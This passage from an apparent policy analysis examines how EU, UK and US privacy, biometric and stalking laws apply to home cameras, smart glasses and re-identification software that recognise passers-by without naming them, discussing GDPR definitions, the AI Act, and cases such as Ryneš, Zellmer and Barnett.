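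Glasses are a partial exception because they usually connect to a phone by Bluetooth. Yves Jeanrenaud, a sociology professor and hobbyist developer, wrote an Android app called Nearby Glasses that uses Bluetooth to detect them. He wrote it after reading about men who filmed women with Meta's glasses, according to 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby*.

The app described in Help Net Security's *Android app uses Bluetooth signals to detect nearby smart glasses* scans for the identification that Bluetooth devices broadcast. Each manufacturer has a publicly listed number, and the app looks for the numbers of companies known to make smart glasses, such as Meta, its partner Luxottica, and Snap. If the signal is strong enough, it shows the user the message "Smart Glasses are probably nearby."

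The "probably" is necessary because the number identifies a company, not a product. Meta also makes virtual-reality headsets, and TechSpot reported that headsets set off false alarms. Glasses broadcast their product name mostly while pairing with a phone. Jeanrenaud warns in notes copied on the site codekk that the app's users will rarely catch that moment, because people who mean to film in a bar usually set up their glasses beforehand. To catch lesser-known brands, the app also searches for names and codes from HeyCyan, a software kit that several manufacturers use. The app misses glasses that match nothing on its lists.

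The app detects smart glasses within about 10 to 15 meters outdoors and 3 to 10 meters in an indoor crowd, according to Briefly's *New App Detects the Radio Fingerprint of Smart Glasses*, but it doesn't show who is wearing them. Blink's cameras can recognize a face from three meters at most. If glasses have about the same limit, a user outdoors would often get the warning in time to turn away. A matcher that uses clothing and build might still recognize her from beyond the app's range.

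The app detects the glasses, not what their owner does with the pictures. A tourist taking snapshots sets off the same warning as a stalker, so needless alerts will become more common as more people buy smart glasses. The matching would probably run on the wearer's phone, which the app can't distinguish from any other phone. Filming with that phone instead of glasses triggers no alert, and neither does the former husband's doorbell.

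## European law on people who are singled out but not named

In the European Union, a woman whose phone can't warn her about a camera may still have legal rights against its owner, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since 2018. Suppose a man's front-door camera faces the street and recognizes her by clothing and build whenever she passes. The camera does the matching itself and keeps an embedding and the times she passed, but no faceprint or name. Whether the GDPR protects her depends on what kind of data this is and whether the law applies to a private person at home.

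### Whether an unnamed embedding is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify her directly or indirectly, for example from a name, an identification number, location data or factors specific to her physical identity. Data that doesn't include a name can therefore still be personal data.

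Under Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the controller or by anyone else. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the camera's owner. The woman's embedding exists to single her out from everyone else who passes the gate. Read strictly, though, the recital lists singling out as a means of identifying someone, which leaves room to argue that the owner has distinguished her from other people without identifying her.

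That argument is weak for a camera. The owner can walk out and speak to her, follow her home or show her picture to a neighbor, and he is reasonably likely to have all of these means. In its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national privacy regulators, treats people in a monitored space as identifiable from their looks. Its predecessor reasoned in 2007 that video surveillance as a whole counts as processing data about identifiable people, even if some of them can't be identified in practice. Nguyen and colleagues, who cite that opinion, conclude that running re-ID on pictures of people always involves processing personal data.

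A 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU gives the owner a slightly better argument. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Deloitte never received the database that linked the codes to people, as Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about sharing their comments with Deloitte.

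According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data of this kind are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". They may not be personal data for a recipient with no effective way to trace the people behind them. However, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR, so the reasoning should also apply to the GDPR.

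The camera owner's position is much closer to the SRB's than to Deloitte's. He collected the data himself, and he has the camera, the model and the gallery he needs to recognize the woman again. The ruling would be more useful to someone who obtained a copy of his gallery without having the model or knowing where the camera stood, because that person could not match the 512 numbers in her entry to anything.

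In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several digital laws. The bill could change the definition of personal data. Millendorf notes in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that it would add three sentences to Article 4(1). Information would then not be personal data for a holder who could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. The EDPB and the EDPS objected, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

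The Council, which represents the member states, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council's position would add wording on coded data and on when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which it had not done by then, so the current definition still applies.

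The Commission's version would probably still have covered the man at the gate, since his device recognizes her again. But more would have depended on whether recognizing someone without knowing her name counts as identifying her. The Council's extra wording on identifiability could affect the same question, so it is the part of the bill most relevant to re-ID.

### Whether it is biometric data

The GDPR gives some kinds of personal data extra protection. Article 9 forbids processing them unless an exception applies, and it covers biometric data when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Under Article 4(14), biometric data result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The EDPB draws three tests from these two articles:

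- the data must relate to physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics;
- they must result from specific technical processing, which ordinary video footage does not;
- the purpose must be to identify a person uniquely.

An embedding meets the second test, because a network has computed it from the picture. The other two are harder.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the rules on biometric identification probably don't cover re-ID. They analyze the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for police, which defines biometric data in the same terms. They start from the usual legal view that biometric features are distinctive of a person and stable for long periods of that person's life. Most re-ID networks learn from low-resolution pictures that show few such features, and instead match people on "soft" traits such as hair color, body shape, clothes and bags, none of which is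 unique to one person.

An embedding also mixes these traits, so it may be impossible to tell whether the network relied on the person's build or her bag for a given match. In the same paper's tests, pictures cropped to the upper clothing scored about three-quarters as well as pictures of the whole person. The last step in the argument is that if such a mixture counted as biometric, every AI search for a person's appearance would become biometric identification, and the line between biometric and ordinary personal data would blur.

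The EDPB's Guidelines support part of this with the example of a shop that uses cameras to sort customers by age and gender and choose advertisements accordingly. The system stays outside Article 9 if it creates no templates (stored measurements, such as embeddings) that could identify individuals. Nguyen and colleagues cite this example and add that the Guidelines don't settle what happens when a system accumulates many soft traits.

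They do not discuss the next passage, on returning visitors. There the EDPB considers a controller who stores biometric templates to detect when a person re-enters an area or enters another one, such as a shop that shows people tailored advertisements as they move around. Because the purpose is unique identification, the operation would "from the start fall under Article 9", even though the shop only needs to recognize the same customer again and doesn't need anyone's name. The passage comes very close to describing the man's camera, except that his camera watches a front gate instead of a shop.

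This probably decides the third test against him, but not the first. The passage assumes that the stored templates are already biometric, and its example of a template is a set of facial measurements. The Guidelines are also the regulators' interpretation, which a court could reject. So the remaining dispute is about what the embedding captures. If the network relies on a green coat, Nguyen and colleagues are probably right that the embedding is not biometric, but if it relies on build, the data relate to a lasting physical characteristic.

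Their argument therefore becomes weaker as long-term re-ID improves. A network that still picks the right person in three searches out of four after a change of clothes must be using something more stable than the clothes. A developer can turn a network that relies on clothes into one that relies on more stable features by changing the training pictures, so two cameras with nearly identical software could fall on different sides of Article 9. The clothes-swapping test that would check Plumerai's claim about biometric data would also help show which side a camera falls on. The argument is harder to make for home systems that learn a person's body from a recognized face, because the faceprint is biometric even if the rest of the data is not.

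Article 9 might also apply to repeated sightings. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these can reveal sensitive facts, for instance if the same person often enters a religious or political building. The EDPB does not treat footage of a church as sensitive in itself, but it expects the controller to take special care. A gallery that lists one woman's weekly visits to a mosque is much more revealing than footage of the building.

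If Article 9 applies, the man has almost no lawful way to run his camera. Private operators usually need explicit consent from everyone the system processes, including people it compares with the gallery and then rejects. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hotel uses facial recognition to identify important guests who have agreed to it, but the system is unlawful unless all the other guests it scans have agreed too. A camera looking for one woman computes an embedding for every passer-by, and walking into view is not consent.

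If Article 9 doesn't apply, the camera's owner still needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the person filmed. The EDPB requires a real and present reason, such as recent vandalism nearby, and surveillance that is necessary for it. Surveillance is normally necessary only up to the edge of the property, and the controller should consider blocking out or pixelating the rest of the picture. Learning when a particular woman walks past meets none of these conditions. Whether the data is biometric therefore matters less for a stalker, who has no lawful basis either way, than for ordinary owners and for companies whose cameras merge a gardener's 34 alerts into one.

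### Whether the law reaches a man at home

All of this assumes that the GDPR applies to a private person. Article 2(2)(c), the household exemption, excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The leading case on cameras is the Court of Justice's *Ryneš* ruling of December 2014.

František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on it. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and saved the video to a hard disk. When someone broke a window with a slingshot, the recording helped the police find two suspects. One of them challenged the use of the camera, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people on the path without their consent.

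The Court decided that the exemption didn't cover him, because constant recording that covers, "even partially, a public space" and points outward from the private setting is not purely personal or household activity. His reasons for filming could count in his favor only on the question of whether the recording was lawful. The Court was interpreting the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, and the EDPB applies the same narrow reading to the GDPR.

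The man at the gate is in Ryneš's position, so the GDPR applies to him. A court would probably not treat his device as more private than a hard disk full of video, even if he argued that storing only embeddings, and only when somebody passes, is not constant recording. The camera watches the street all day and adds personal data to the gallery each time it sees a person.

Whether the exemption applies is less clear when the camera points elsewhere. It does apply in the EDPB's example of a fenced garden that only the owner and his family regularly enter. The former husband's camera, however, might be in his own hallway, where his ex-wife collects the children. For cameras inside the home, the EDPB suggests looking at whether the owner has a personal relationship with the person filmed, whether the scale suggests professional activity, and how badly the surveillance could affect that person.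 No single factor is decisive, and here their past relationship presumably favors the exemption while the danger to her weighs against it. The law is therefore least certain about former partners, the stalkers who most often have a camera in a place their victim visits.

It is also unclear whether the household exemption covers camera glasses. The EDPB treats a tourist who films his holiday for friends and a mountain biker who records her descent as exempt, even if strangers appear in the footage. But neither of them is trying to recognize those strangers later. Someone whose glasses store an embedding of every person he meets would have a much weaker claim to the exemption, though his case also differs from that of Ryneš, who used a fixed camera.

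Where the GDPR does apply, the owner must tell people about the camera, typically with a sign, and the woman can ask for a copy of her data or have unlawfully kept data erased. The EDPB accepts that an operator may be unable to find one visitor in hours of video, so in a busy shopping mall she should say when she was there to within about an hour. An operator with a re-ID gallery would find it hard to argue this, because the software can find her from a photograph.

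The person being tracked can use these rights only if she knows about the camera. In *Ryneš*, the camera's owner gave his recording to the police, and a suspect then had reason to challenge it. If a man keeps his alerts to himself, nobody else has the opportunity to challenge them.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, places most of its duties on suppliers. It may therefore be better suited to software whose use nobody can see, since a regulator can examine a product before anyone misuses it.

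The AI Act's definition of biometric data is broader on paper than the GDPR's. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 3(34) covers personal data from specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, without requiring that the data allow unique identification. An embedding that reflects a person's build could therefore qualify even if it is too imprecise to pick out one person in a city. The difference may be small, because under recital 14 the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition.

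The strictest relevant duties depend on a second definition, that of a remote biometric identification system. This is an AI system for identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The camera works at a distance and its gallery looks like a reference database, but it is again unclear whether the system is "identifying" anyone. The Act defines biometric identification as recognition "for the purpose of establishing the identity of a natural person", and does not specify whether "the woman from Monday" is an identity. It would be under the EDPB's approach to returning visitors, but not if a court took "identity" to mean civil identity.

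The Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces covers only police use. Annex III lists other remote biometric identification as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and have it assessed before sale. Risk management must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which now includes stalking for a camera that recognizes passers-by.

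A high-risk system must also be able to keep logs. For remote biometric identification, the logs must cover each period of use, the database searched and the input that led to a match. On a private device, the logs might never reach the company, but they would be very useful to an examiner with a seized phone.

A provider can influence whether these duties apply, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that advertises "fewer duplicate alerts" has a better case for staying out of the high-risk category than one that advertises "know when she's back", even if both use the same matcher.

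None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them in July 2026. That law is already in force, unlike the pending bill of the same name that would amend the GDPR. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard only in October 2026.

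The dates make no difference to the man himself, because Article 2(10) excludes the obligations of individuals who use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The Act's definition of a deployer, its term for a user with duties, also leaves them out. This exclusion appears to be wider than the household exemption. Pointing a camera at the street takes its use outside the household exemption under *Ryneš*, but it does not make the owner a professional.

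The same amending law shows how the EU could regulate suppliers of re-ID. It banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images, effective December 2, 2026. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers tools intended for that purpose. It also covers tools that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images, if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A provider can therefore be in breach even if no regulator has observed anyone using its tool.

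A comparable rule for re-ID could prohibit products sold for tracking an individual without her knowledge and require safeguards in other re-ID products. It would be harder to write, because an intimate image is recognizably harmful on its own, while a re-ID system produces the same kind of alert whether it detects the user's gardener or his former wife.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's text in its own law after leaving the EU, including the definitions of personal and biometric data and the household exemption. The case closest to the example is *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), in which a county court judge in Oxford found that a man had broken data protection law by using home cameras that captured his neighbor's movements and conversations. Protecting his property didn't justify filming and recording sound so far beyond it. A county court doesn't set binding precedent, but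 the case shows that a neighbor can sue without waiting for the regulator. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but British companies that sell AI systems in the EU must comply with the EU's Act.

### User, app maker, device maker, model publisher

The GDPR's main duties fall on controllers. If the man's camera faces the street, he is one, because he chooses whom to watch and why. It is less clear whether the company that wrote the software is one too. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors who "provide the means" for household activities, but this covers the company only if it is already a controller or a processor, meaning it handles data on a controller's behalf. A company that matches faces on its own servers, as Ring does, handles the data and falls under the GDPR. A company whose software runs entirely on the customer's device and sends nothing back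 probably does not.

The Court of Justice has left some room for the opposite view. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, it held that the religious community could be jointly responsible for the notes even without access to them. But the community had organized and encouraged the preaching, whereas a company that sells a camera with a matcher in it has much less influence over what each owner does. For makers who are not controllers, the GDPR offers only recital 78, which says producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

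The AI Act fills part of this gap, since a provider's duties don't depend on receiving data. These duties apply to an app maker and to a camera company that sells someone else's matcher under its own brand. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, and an app store might count as a distributor.

Model publishers have the fewest obligations. A re-ID network contains no list of people, so publishing one does not process the passer-by's data, although training it processed the data of the people in the training pictures. The AI Act's rules for models cover only general-purpose models, which do not include a network that turns a picture of a person into an embedding. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. Supplying a system counts as "placing on the market" only in the course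 of a commercial activity, and many people who share code for free are not engaged in one.

| Who | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a camera facing the street | Applies | No duties |
| Owner of a camera inside the home, or wearer of glasses | Uncertain | No duties |
| App maker that matches on its servers | Applies | High-risk duties from December 2027, if the product counts as remote biometric identification |
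| App or device maker whose product matches locally | Probably doesn't apply | The same |
| Publisher of a model alone | Applies to the training pictures | Probably none |

Someone who builds a matcher from free parts might count as a provider under the AI Act. A provider can be an individual, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, and the exclusion for personal activity mentions only deployers. A regulator seems very unlikely to apply that reading to a man running a script on his home computer. In practice, the GDPR is the EU privacy law most likely to apply to him, and enforcing it would usually require a complaint from the woman he is watching.

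## United States biometric privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, so the rights of the woman who walks past the man's gate depend mainly on which state the gate is in. State biometric laws mostly protect measurements of the face, hands, eyes and voice, so they may not cover a matcher that recognizes her by her coat and build.

### What Illinois protects

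Illinois has the law that companies fear most, because it lets individuals sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, defines biometric identifiers as fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and any "scan of hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color." It also protects biometric information, which is information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone.

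Suppose the man's camera matches the woman by clothing and build. Her lawyer could argue that the statute excludes only the kind of description a clerk writes on a form, not an embedding of 512 numbers. Even if a judge agreed, the embedding would still have to come from one of the scans the statute lists, and the list does not include the body. Some body-matching networks also learn to use the face. If tests with blurred faces showed that this one did, her best argument would be that the embedding is partly a scan of face geometry.

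The legislature's findings contrast biometrics with Social Security numbers, which people can change after a leak. This helps explain why the law's short list leaves out clothing, which people can also change, but not why it leaves out build, which they can't easily change.

If the camera computes a faceprint instead, BIPA requires a "private entity" to tell the woman in writing, before collecting it, what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to obtain her written consent. An entity that possesses faceprints must also publish a schedule for destroying them no later than three years after the person's last interaction with it. It may not sell them, and it needs her consent for most disclosures.

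BIPA defines a private entity to include "any individual" and has no household exemption. Read literally, it requires the man to get a signature from every passer-by before his camera measures their faces. He would have no practical way to do this, so he could not lawfully run the feature on a camera that faces the street.

If he ran it anyway, the woman could sue him herself and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if greater, plus legal fees. A court could also order him to stop. A 2024 amendment limits her to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method. If the camera scanned her face twice a week for a year, she would have at most one $5,000 award for the collection rather than 104. According to Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026), legislators wanted to stop "runaway" damages against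 businesses. The amendment also reduces what a victim can recover from a stalker, though the injunction may matter more to her than the money.

### Zellmer: a face that Facebook could not identify

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. He sued under BIPA over Tag Suggestions, a feature that proposed names for the people in a picture. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how it worked:

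1. Facebook looked for faces in an uploaded photograph and cropped them.
2. It centered and scaled each crop.
3. It tried to turn the crop into a "face signature", a string of numbers.
4. It compared the signature with stored "face templates" and deleted the signature at once, whether or not it found a match.

Facebook made templates only for its own users. It compared each signature only with the templates of people who were connected to the uploader and had turned on face recognition. Zellmer had no template, so Facebook could not match a signature to him.

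The trial judge had ruled for Meta because a company can't be expected to get consent from total strangers. The appeals court rejected that reasoning. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, and the court concluded that the legislature must have meant to include people who are not customers. This part of the ruling helps the woman at the gate, who has no relationship with the camera's owner or maker.

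Zellmer still lost, because the judges held that a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying someone. They cited the ordinary meaning of "identifier", noted that everything on BIPA's list is unique to a person, and pointed to other parts of the law that depend on identification. They also relied on *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a 2020 ruling about Apple's Photos app, which held that BIPA applies if a face scan could identify a person, even if the company never uses it for that. A higher court later vacated that ruling on other grounds.

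The remaining question was whether Facebook's signatures could identify Zellmer. A Meta product manager testified that nobody could reverse-engineer the signatures, that they did not describe the geometry of the face, and that Facebook did not store them. Zellmer answered that a signature could predict age and gender. The judges replied that knowing a person's gender only cuts the pool of candidates roughly in half, and they saw no factual dispute left for a trial.

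The Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, had argued in its *SIA BIPA Amicus Brief* (2023) that BIPA covers neither scans of unidentifiable people nor momentary scans. The judges accepted Meta's version of the first argument and, in a footnote, left the second undecided. *Zellmer* therefore doesn't establish that brief capture is lawful when a device computes a faceprint for everyone and immediately discards those it doesn't need.

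Eric Goldman, a law professor, doubted that the ruling would settle much, because courts don't ordinarily treat the Ninth Circuit as the leading authority on an Illinois statute (*Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, 2024). He expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts followed the ruling. If they didn't, the Illinois Supreme Court might have to resolve the disagreement.

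### Barnett: data that stays on the customer's phone

In *Barnett v. Apple Inc.* (2022), the Illinois Appellate Court considered data that plainly could identify people. David Barnett and two others sued over Face ID and Touch ID, which unlock Apple devices by face or fingerprint. The trial court dismissed the complaint without hearing evidence, and all three appellate justices agreed.

BIPA puts several duties on an entity "in possession" of biometric data, and the justices read possession in its ordinary sense of having something under one's control. Users, rather than Apple, had that control because they chose whether to turn the features on, the data stayed on their own devices, and they could delete it. The justices also found that Apple had not "collected" or "captured" the data, because each user had captured her own face or fingerprint with the tool Apple supplied.

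Federal judges have disagreed about whether a company possesses faceprints kept on its customers' devices, mostly in cases about photo apps. Photo apps are closer to the man's camera than Face ID is, because they make faceprints of whoever appears in the pictures. In 2021, before *Barnett*, a federal judge in Illinois let the claims over Apple's Photos app proceed in a second *Hazlitt* ruling, holding that a company can possess data without controlling it exclusively (UB Greensfelder, 2021). According to WIRED, a judge certified that case as a class action in June 2026, and several motions were still undecided in July. In 2024 another federal judge dismissed a nearly identical suit against Samsung because Samsung had never received or accessed the face data its software generated.

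### Why neither decision fits the man's camera

A company that sells an on-device matcher could cite *Zellmer* to argue that a faceprint without a name identifies nobody, and *Barnett* to argue that the customer possesses it anyway. But the facts that decided each case are missing at the gate.

| | Facebook's face signature | Apple's Face ID | Faceprint from the gate camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose face | A non-user in a friend's photograph | The device's own user | A stranger walking past |
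| How long it lasts | A fraction of a second | Until the user deletes it | As long as the owner likes |
| Compared with | Templates of the uploader's connections | The next attempt to unlock the device | Later passers-by |
| Who can delete it | Facebook, which did so at once | The person whose face it is | Someone else |

The stored faceprint looks more like Facebook's templates than its signatures. In *Patel v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit had described making a template of someone's face from uploaded photographs as the harm that BIPA targets. The owner can also link an entry labeled only "person 17" to a name later if he finds the woman's social media account and matches her profile picture using the same model.

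Meta's argument about reverse engineering should carry less weight for re-identification. The law firm Mintz (2024) thinks the judges in *Zellmer* found it persuasive that nobody could turn a signature back into something usable as an identifier in the future. Re-identification requires only a second picture and the same model, so nobody has to turn the numbers back into a face. If irreversibility were enough to escape BIPA, the law would probably cover very few modern face-recognition systems, because most store embeddings.

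The company's better argument is about the word "identify", which the *Zellmer* judges defined by quoting a dictionary: "identify" means to ascertain someone's identity. As with the EU's AI Act, this leaves it unclear whether "the woman from Monday" is an identity. The judges did not have to decide, since Facebook couldn't have recognized Zellmer a second time from a signature it had deleted.

*Barnett* gives the company a stronger defense, but its reasoning depends on the user and the subject being the same person. The woman at the gate cannot refuse the feature, switch it off or erase her data, as a Face ID user can. A court could still decide that the company lacks possession, as the judge did in Samsung's case. Under *Barnett*, the man, who set up the camera and controls the gallery, would then have captured her face himself.

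An Illinois court might not hold a homeowner to BIPA, although the definition suggests it would. In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit relied on *Bond v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court declined to apply a chemical weapons law to a woman who had put irritants on the door knob of her husband's mistress, even though the law's definition covered those substances. A homeowner could similarly argue that BIPA was not meant for doorbells, because its findings discuss grocery stores and financial transactions. But BIPA expressly names individuals, and Illinois courts apply clear language even when the result is harsh. A man who used the camera to track a particular woman would also be a much less sympathetic defendant than one who had left a default setting on.

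### Meta's distinction between local and central databases

The argument over possession became public in 2026 because of NameTag, Meta's unreleased face-recognition feature for its glasses. Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told WIRED that helping wearers recognize people they have already met is "distinct from connecting glasses to a central database of people in the world". He said Meta was not building such a system.

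WIRED replied that nobody had accused Meta of building one. Its analysis had found a database on each phone that Meta's servers could fill, and it inferred that Meta might be preparing to argue that this design complies with the letter of the Illinois and Texas laws. Meta has not made that argument publicly, but it has reason to care, having paid $650 million to settle claims over Tag Suggestions.

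BIPA regulates collecting and possessing biometric data and has no rule about central or local databases, so where the data is stored matters mainly as evidence of who controls it. WIRED interprets the court decisions similarly and reports that judges have considered whether the feature is optional, whether users can disable it, and whether the company could ever access the data.

Under that test, NameTag's legal position depends partly on where each faceprint came from. If Meta's servers sent a faceprint to a phone, Meta must have obtained it first, and storing a copy locally would not change that. *Barnett* would help Meta much more with faceprints that the phone made from the wearer's surroundings and never sent back. Even then, the people in view would not have chosen the feature. Meta's technology chief described a narrower version that would remember people who had introduced themselves,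 but telling a wearer your name would not amount to the written consent that BIPA requires.

Some critics consider the local design worse. *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay, argues that earlier face-recognition systems at least had a location, such as a police control room, whereas this one would give the ability to whoever happens to be nearby. The subtitle's claim that no law protects bystanders is too strong for Illinois, where the Ninth Circuit read BIPA as covering total strangers, but it fairly describes the practical problem. Thousands of people can bring one class action against a company that holds their faceprints. If the wearers hold them instead, each person would have to find the right wearer and sue him separately, for a few thousand dollars.

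The local design still avoids a central store of data that a company could leak or hand to the police, but it does not protect anyone from the man at the gate.

### Texas and Washington

The Texas *Business and Commerce Code* protects nearly the same list of biometric identifiers as Illinois law, including a "record of hand or face geometry". Anyone who captures one for a commercial purpose must first inform the person and get their consent. Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The man at the gate has no commercial purpose, so the law doesn't apply to him. A shop would need consent to recognize returning customers by their faces, but probably not by their coat and build.

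An amendment in force since January 2026 makes the Texas law less useful against suppliers. It exempts handling biometric identifiers to develop or offer AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". A re-ID company could say that its product merges alerts and identifies no one. The amendment also exempts AI for detecting security incidents, harassment or other illegal activity. A maker of security cameras could try to rely on that exemption even if some customers used its cameras to harass people. The Security Industry Association, which had filed the brief in *Zellmer*, welcomed the changes in *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025).

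Under the amended law, a company also can't treat a public photograph of someone, such as one on the internet, as consent to capture her face, unless she made the photograph public herself. This exception could matter for a feature that recognized anyone with a public Instagram account, because people with such accounts often post pictures of themselves. The Texas attorney general was investigating Meta's glasses by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). These provisions may affect how far such a case can go.

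Washington's main biometric law gives the woman no protection. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) covers automatic measurements of biological characteristics "used to identify a specific individual", but it excludes photographs, video and "data generated therefrom", and every embedding in the man's gallery comes from video. The law also applies only to a narrow set of commercial purposes, exempts security uses, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Blink withholds its Known Faces feature in Illinois and Texas but does not list Washington, which fits this difference between the states.

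A later Washington law has a definition much better suited to re-ID. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010*, part of a 2023 act on health data, defines biometric data to include measurements of physical or behavioral characteristics that identify a consumer "individually or in combination with other data". It lists gait patterns, and it protects a consumer "however identified, including by any unique identifier". A gallery number could be such an identifier, so the law could protect the woman even if the system did not store her name.

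This act doesn't cover the man either, because it regulates only legal entities that do business in Washington or target its residents. The maker of his camera may be such an entity, but it has duties only if it helps determine why and how the data is collected, and a company that never receives the data would deny that. *Barnett* raised a similar question, although this act defines "collect" more broadly, to include deriving or otherwise processing data. A court might decide that a company which designs software to derive embeddings by default has determined why and how the data is collected on its customers' behalf.

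### What newer state laws and bills would change

Most biometric privacy laws still do not name gait. The law firm BCLP lists Nevada's health data law, California's Consumer Privacy Act and the Washington act as laws that do, in contrast to the Illinois and Texas statutes. Naming gait also has limited effect, because many re-ID networks work on single pictures, which show posture and build but no walking rhythm. No state appears to have passed a law in 2025 or 2026 aimed at matching people by body shape.

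Recent laws mostly add duties for companies. In May 2026 Louisiana became the twenty-second state with a comprehensive privacy law, and Venable notes that the law requires consent before processing biometric data. Colorado's 2024 amendment to its privacy law has more detailed deletion rules than BIPA. Connecticut has enacted new rules on facial recognition as part of a package on the commercial data economy, according to Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules*.

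The Future of Privacy Forum's *It's Just Math* reports that several states are considering a new exemption, which has reopened the debate over what counts as biometric data. For re-ID, that definition matters more than the number of states with a law, because a matcher that stores only lists of numbers is a borderline case.

Bills on smart glasses have focused on recording. According to LexisNexis, at least 10 states considered such bills in 2026, and most, including one Utah enacted, would keep the glasses out of schools. California's legislature passed a broader bill against secret recording in places such as changing rooms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. He considered its definition of a wearable recording device too broad (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). The bill would not have restricted what software does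 with a lawful recording of a public sidewalk.

A federal bill that lawmakers revived in September would require federal agencies to get explicit authorization from Congress for their biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would not apply to a private person's camera.

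## Stalking offences and limits on camera glasses

Stalking law applies whether or not the offender knows the victim's name or uses software that computes a faceprint. It depends on what the offender did, how often, what they knew and usually how it affected the victim. Most of these elements fit re-ID better than privacy law does. The effect on the victim is harder to establish, because someone who doesn't know about a camera has no reason to fear it yet.

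### What counts as stalking

In 2012, Parliament added two stalking offences for England and Wales to the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. The lesser one, section 2A, carries up to six months in prison, and the more serious one, section 4A, up to ten years. The US federal offence, section 2261A of Title 18 (the federal criminal code), usually carries up to five years if nobody is hurt.

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Effect on the victim |
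|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2A (England and Wales) | Harassment on at least two occasions, through acts associated with stalking | He knew or ought to have known that it was harassment | Normally alarm or distress, as part of harassment |
| Section 4A (England and Wales) | The same | He knew or ought to have known that it would have the effect in the next column | Fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts her daily life |
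| Section 2261A (US federal) | Conduct linked to travel across a state or national border, or at least two acts using the mail, the internet or another "facility" of interstate commerce | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, or to put her under surveillance for one of those purposes | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial emotional distress that he caused, tried to cause or could reasonably be expected to cause |

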